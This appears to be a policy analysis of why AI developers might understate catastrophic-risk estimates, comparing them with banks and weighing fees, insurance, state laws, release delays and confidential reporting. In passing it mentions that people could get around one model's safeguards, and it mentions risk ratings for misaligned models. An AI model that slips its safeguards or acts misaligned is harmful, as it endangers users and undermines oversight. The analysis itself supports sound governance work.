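Banks' risk reports are much easier to test than a developer's would be. A bank makes about 250 value-at-risk forecasts a year, and one that understates its risk by 20% has about a nine in ten chance of leaving the green zone within a year. A developer would make only one forecast a year. Suppose it reports a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe but believes the risk is 1%. If its belief is right, there is still a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. Five developers would take 50 years to make as many forecasts as a bank makes in one. Comparing a developer with its rivals, as Begley and colleagues suggest for banks, would not help while none of them had caused a catastrophe.

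The financial incentives also differ. A bank that lowers its capital requirement by $60 million still has to fund its business, so it saves only the extra cost of using shareholders' money instead of debt. If that cost is five percentage points a year, the bank saves $3 million. A developer that lowers its indemnity fee by $60 million saves the whole $60 million, 20 times as much. A bank gains more from underreporting when capital is scarce, because falling short may force it to cut its dividend, sell new shares at a low price or shrink. Begley and colleagues found the most underreporting under such pressure. A developer short of cash would also gain most from a lower fee, and it would have the fewest assets to lose after a catastrophe.

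The size of the German banks' understatement is harder to apply to developers. A developer that understated a 1% risk by the same proportion, 22% to 29%, would report between 0.71% and 0.78% and save $220 million to $290 million a year. The understatement in the standard example, from 1% to 0.1%, is much larger. Supervised reports might therefore still contain useful information despite the incentive to lower them, as the German estimates did. But the German supervisors approved each model and could compare its results with thousands of defaults. Without those checks, 22% to 29% is more likely to be the low end of developers' understatement than a typical amount.

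The German study also suggests how a government could detect underreporting before any catastrophe. The government could ask several developers to estimate the risk of the same system, and let the estimate affect the fee for only some of them, chosen at random. If those developers consistently gave lower estimates, the difference would measure the effect of the fee. But Behn and colleagues had data on more than 50,000 lending relationships a year, and the government might have five developers. It would need to ask about many systems and many kinds of incident to distinguish a bias of 25% from ordinary disagreement, and the developers who weren't chosen would have to believe that their estimates would never affect their fees.

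## What a lower risk estimate is worth to AI developers in 2026

Banks gained from low risk estimates mainly through one rule, the capital requirement. AI developers face no comparable charge yet. No government appears to charge them a risk-based indemnity fee or to have a bill pending that would create one, so the $0.9 billion saving in the standard example is still hypothetical. But a low estimate can already save a developer money with insurers and regulators, and it can influence investors and customers.

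### No fee yet, and little insurance

Proposals made in 2026 treat government cover as something that does not yet exist. Allen recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear indemnity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. He does not list a fee among its principles. China has announced measures to make AI insurance easier to get, but Allen describes them as a way to speed up adoption, not as a charge for risk.

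Private insurers sell too little cover for a low risk estimate to save a developer much. According to Allen, OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million. If a catastrophe would use up the whole policy and the insurer charged exactly its expected loss, a developer that reported a 0.1% risk instead of 1% would save $2.7 million a year. That is 0.3% of what the same false report would save on the indemnity fee. If the insurer charged five times its expected loss, the saving would still be only $13.5 million a year.

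Many insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Allen cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. A few specialists sell explicit AI cover, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Allen thinks the most basic problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, so they can't set a price.

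A policy that excludes AI costs the same whatever risk the developer reports, so exclusions reduce the premium savings from a low estimate. But they may make a low estimate more useful for winning sales, because most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI. A business that has to bear the losses from a model's failure has more reason to choose a developer that seems safe.

The premium saving could grow if insurers return. Trout and colleagues think that companies using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the insurance industry coordinates. A developer that could buy $5 billion of cover on the same terms would save $45 million a year by telling the standard lie.

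### What the state laws require

Three US states have passed laws requiring developers of advanced AI to report on safety. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes the duties in all three, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits in Illinois.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
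| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a risk report. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a summary of their assessment of such risks when they release a new model. They must also regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

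Developers must describe their risk under these rules, but the descriptions don't provide the single probability that Trout's survey would collect. A developer can meet these duties by calling its risk low. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Because there is no agreed method for estimating the risk, that exception could cover almost any low estimate.

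The fines are small compared with Anthropic's revenue. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and California's limit is $1 million per violation. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $184 million a day, or $1 million in less than eight minutes.

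But a developer that reports a high risk under these laws does not automatically owe a fee or have to stop work. It therefore gains little from a low estimate unless a high one would lead someone to restrict its work. The main regulatory saving depends on powers governments already have and rules they may add later.

### What a delay would cost

The most expensive restriction now under discussion is a delay. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait. Under the proposal, a developer could still sell the new model during the wait, but its successors would take longer to build.

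No developer has published the cost of such a wait, but Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate. The estimate starts with a simpler and harsher rule, under which a developer that reported a risk above some threshold could not release a new model for 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.555 billion in the second quarter to $16.956 billion in the third, an increase of about $57 million a day, from $127 million to $184 million. Delaying a new model by 60 days would cost $3.4 billion in revenue, and by 90 days $5.2 billion, if the model would have added another $57 million a day, customers kept buying the older models in the meantime, and the developer never recovered the delayed sales.

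Assuming that computing and other costs would have taken half of that revenue, the developer would lose $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion. Anthropic's accounts don't show whether half is right. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but only after spending $5.0 billion on expensive short-term computing and recording $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches donations.

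Amodei's wait would cost less than a delayed release, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make them 20% faster. Work that takes 50 days with it would take 60 days without it, so a 60-day wait would delay the next model by 10 days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 15.

| What the rule delays | Cost of 60 days | Cost of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | $11.1 billion in revenue | $16.6 billion in revenue |
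| Release of a new model | $3.4 billion in revenue | $5.2 billion in revenue |
| Release of a new model, after costs | $1.7 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Use of a new model in research, after costs | $290 million | $430 million |

The first row is a ceiling, since neither rule would stop a developer from selling its existing models. The other estimates could be too high, because some of Anthropic's growth must have come from new customers and more computing power, not from better models. They could also be too low, because they leave out customers who switch to a rival and never return. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rule delayed every developer, none would fall far behind the others, but one that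 escaped the delay with a low risk estimate would gain on all of them.

The smallest estimated saving in the table, $290 million, is 290 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. A regulator would also miss some false reports. If it caught one in ten, the fine would have to be $2.9 billion to cancel that saving, and about $17 billion to cancel the saving from avoiding a 60-day release delay.

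An honesty reward would have to be just as large. A developer that believed its risk was 2% could avoid a rule that applied at 1% by reporting just under 1%. If the rule would delay its release by 60 days, then by the earlier threshold calculation, a logarithmic reward would need a scale of about $440 billion to make that lie unprofitable.

#### When a government acts without a rule

A government can also stop sales without any law on risk reports. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026), Anthropic believed the government had acted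 after discovering that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to June 12 and the return of the models to July 1. If the two models had brought in a fifth of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, a share assumed here for illustration, losing them for those 19 days would have cost the company about $480 million in sales.

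If Anthropic was right about what caused the order, a single finding about risk took its most advanced products off the market, and no published threshold had specified which findings would do so. Anthropic did not trigger the order by reporting a high probability of catastrophe. A developer that doesn't know where the threshold is can't be sure that a candid report is safe, so it may understate its risk even when no rule requires a response.

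### Anthropic's August risk report

The best-documented case of a developer's low estimate concerns the speed of its research, not the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

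The public version of Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but the private version expressed less certainty, Brinsa reported. In its November review, METR found that the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

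The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but readers could not have known from it that the figure was within 2% of a threshold that brings new duties. Once the figure reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity, search those records for threats from people and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically.

Anthropic publicly changed its position as it prepared to sell shares. In its first prospectus, on October 26, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. In a revised version on November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, Anthropic stated that it had met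 the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

An understatement does not show a financial motive. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, the date the August report covered. The later decision could rest on newer evidence, since progress had continued. Experts also disagreed about when the threshold was crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's public findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it by early November. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

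Other parts of the August report fit a financial motive poorly. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed that one of its classifiers for preventing misuse had a gap it had not noticed for eleven months. And it gave METR the private version that revealed the understatement, although it kept the right to redact METR's review.

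It is unclear which answer would have made Anthropic more money. A higher figure could bring new duties and worry regulators, but it could also attract investors who want faster progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as putting self-improving AI at the core of the business plan. He also thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic has since accepted at least one cost by delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If the release is delayed by the same amount, Anthropic would lose about $2.4 billion in revenue, based on the estimate above.

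We can't tell from one report by one company whether a low risk estimate reflects a motive to underreport or an error. Telling them apart would take a comparison like the one Behn and colleagues made with German banks.

### One estimate with several readers

If a developer's fee is computed only from other people's estimates, the developer can't reduce it by reporting a lower risk. But doing so still brings every other saving if regulators, insurers, investors and customers also read the report. The table compares these savings. The investor figure assumes a $500 billion company whose shares would lose 1% of their value if it published the higher estimate.

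| Reader | What the developer avoids | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that sets an indemnity fee | A higher fee | $0.9 billion a year |
| Insurer with a $300 million limit | A higher premium | $2.7 million a year |
| Regulator | A 60-day release delay | $1.7 billion per model |
| Investors | A 1% fall in the share price | $5 billion |

If the report is excluded from the fee calculation, the government doesn't have to offer a reward larger than the $0.9 billion in fees that a developer could save by underreporting. But if the report is public and also decides whether the developer faces a delay, the developer can still gain $6.7 billion by reporting a lower risk. The small honesty reward that works for a report with no other effects would then be far too low.

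The investor figure is the most uncertain, because nobody knows how share prices would respond to a stated probability of catastrophe. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on November 30, when the company announced its 14-day wait and the delay to its next model. The week before, they had fallen below their initial price of $83. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution. Customers may also respect a developer that admits to problems.

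If some readers reward a high estimate and others punish it, the government cannot predict the direction or size of the bias. It would need to know how each group would react before it could correct the report, and those reactions could change with the share price or a new contract. A developer about to sell shares has different reasons to distort its estimate from one waiting for a license.

### Confidential reports

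The simplest way to reduce the number of readers is to keep the report secret. California already does this in part. SB 53 exempts summaries of internal risks from the state's public records law, so investors and customers never see them and can't respond to them. The regulator still can, so a lower risk estimate could still save the developer the cost of a delay.

The differences between the two versions of Anthropic's August report are consistent with developers being more candid in private. But Anthropic may have had other reasons for them, such as keeping its research methods from competitors, the reason it gave for redacting METR's later study.

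Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. METR noted that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Zinner points out that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic based its November 10 decision partly on what it expected from future models, so outsiders could not check that decision. All three versions of the prospectus were public, so Zinner could compare them and notice that Anthropic had added an admission in one version and, in the next, removed a statement that no current model exceeded the threshold.

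Publishing risk reports can also improve safety directly. Amodei argues that companies copy one another's safety practices when those practices help attract staff, and sometimes customers. People can choose an employer for its candor about risk only if they can see its disclosures. A confidential system would produce more honest reports but weaken this competitive pressure.

The government could publish combined results instead. Suppose four developers report a risk of 0.1% and a fifth reports 2%. The public would see the average, 0.48%, which is higher than four of the five had reported. Customers would not know which developer to avoid, and the four safer companies would share the blame. With only five developers, a large change in the average might also let insiders guess who had caused it.

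### Separate reports for separate uses

A government could also collect different information for different purposes. A research agency could collect confidential probabilities, a regulator could base restrictions on test results, and an insurer could base premiums on records of past incidents. Investors would get the account of risk that securities law requires. Fewer people would then use the developer's stated probability, so the developer would have less reason to distort it.

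Incident reports are the easiest to separate from the company that files them, because an incident can be useful to other companies even if nobody knows where it happened. By contrast, a probability of catastrophe is useful mainly if the reader knows whose system it describes. Both Allen and Trout et al. recommend an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report hazards in confidence.

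Giving a sealed risk estimate separately from public disclosures works only if the sealed report stays out of investors' hands. A company that sells shares to the public can be sued if its prospectus leaves out important risks. If a developer put its risk at 5% in a sealed report but called the same risk remote in its prospectus, investors could use the sealed report as evidence that the prospectus was misleading. Suppose the developer sees a 5% chance that the sealed report will come out and cost its shareholders $5 billion. The expected cost is $250 million, enough to make the developer lower its sealed estimate unless the reward for honesty is larger.

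A law could forbid the use of sealed reports in lawsuits, so that developers would risk less by reporting honestly. But people harmed in a disaster would lose the best evidence of what the developer knew beforehand, and a developer that had knowingly taken a large risk would be harder to hold liable. The government could instead protect only the stated probability and let courts see the underlying test results. Victims could then show what results the developer had seen, but not how dangerous it had believed its system to be.
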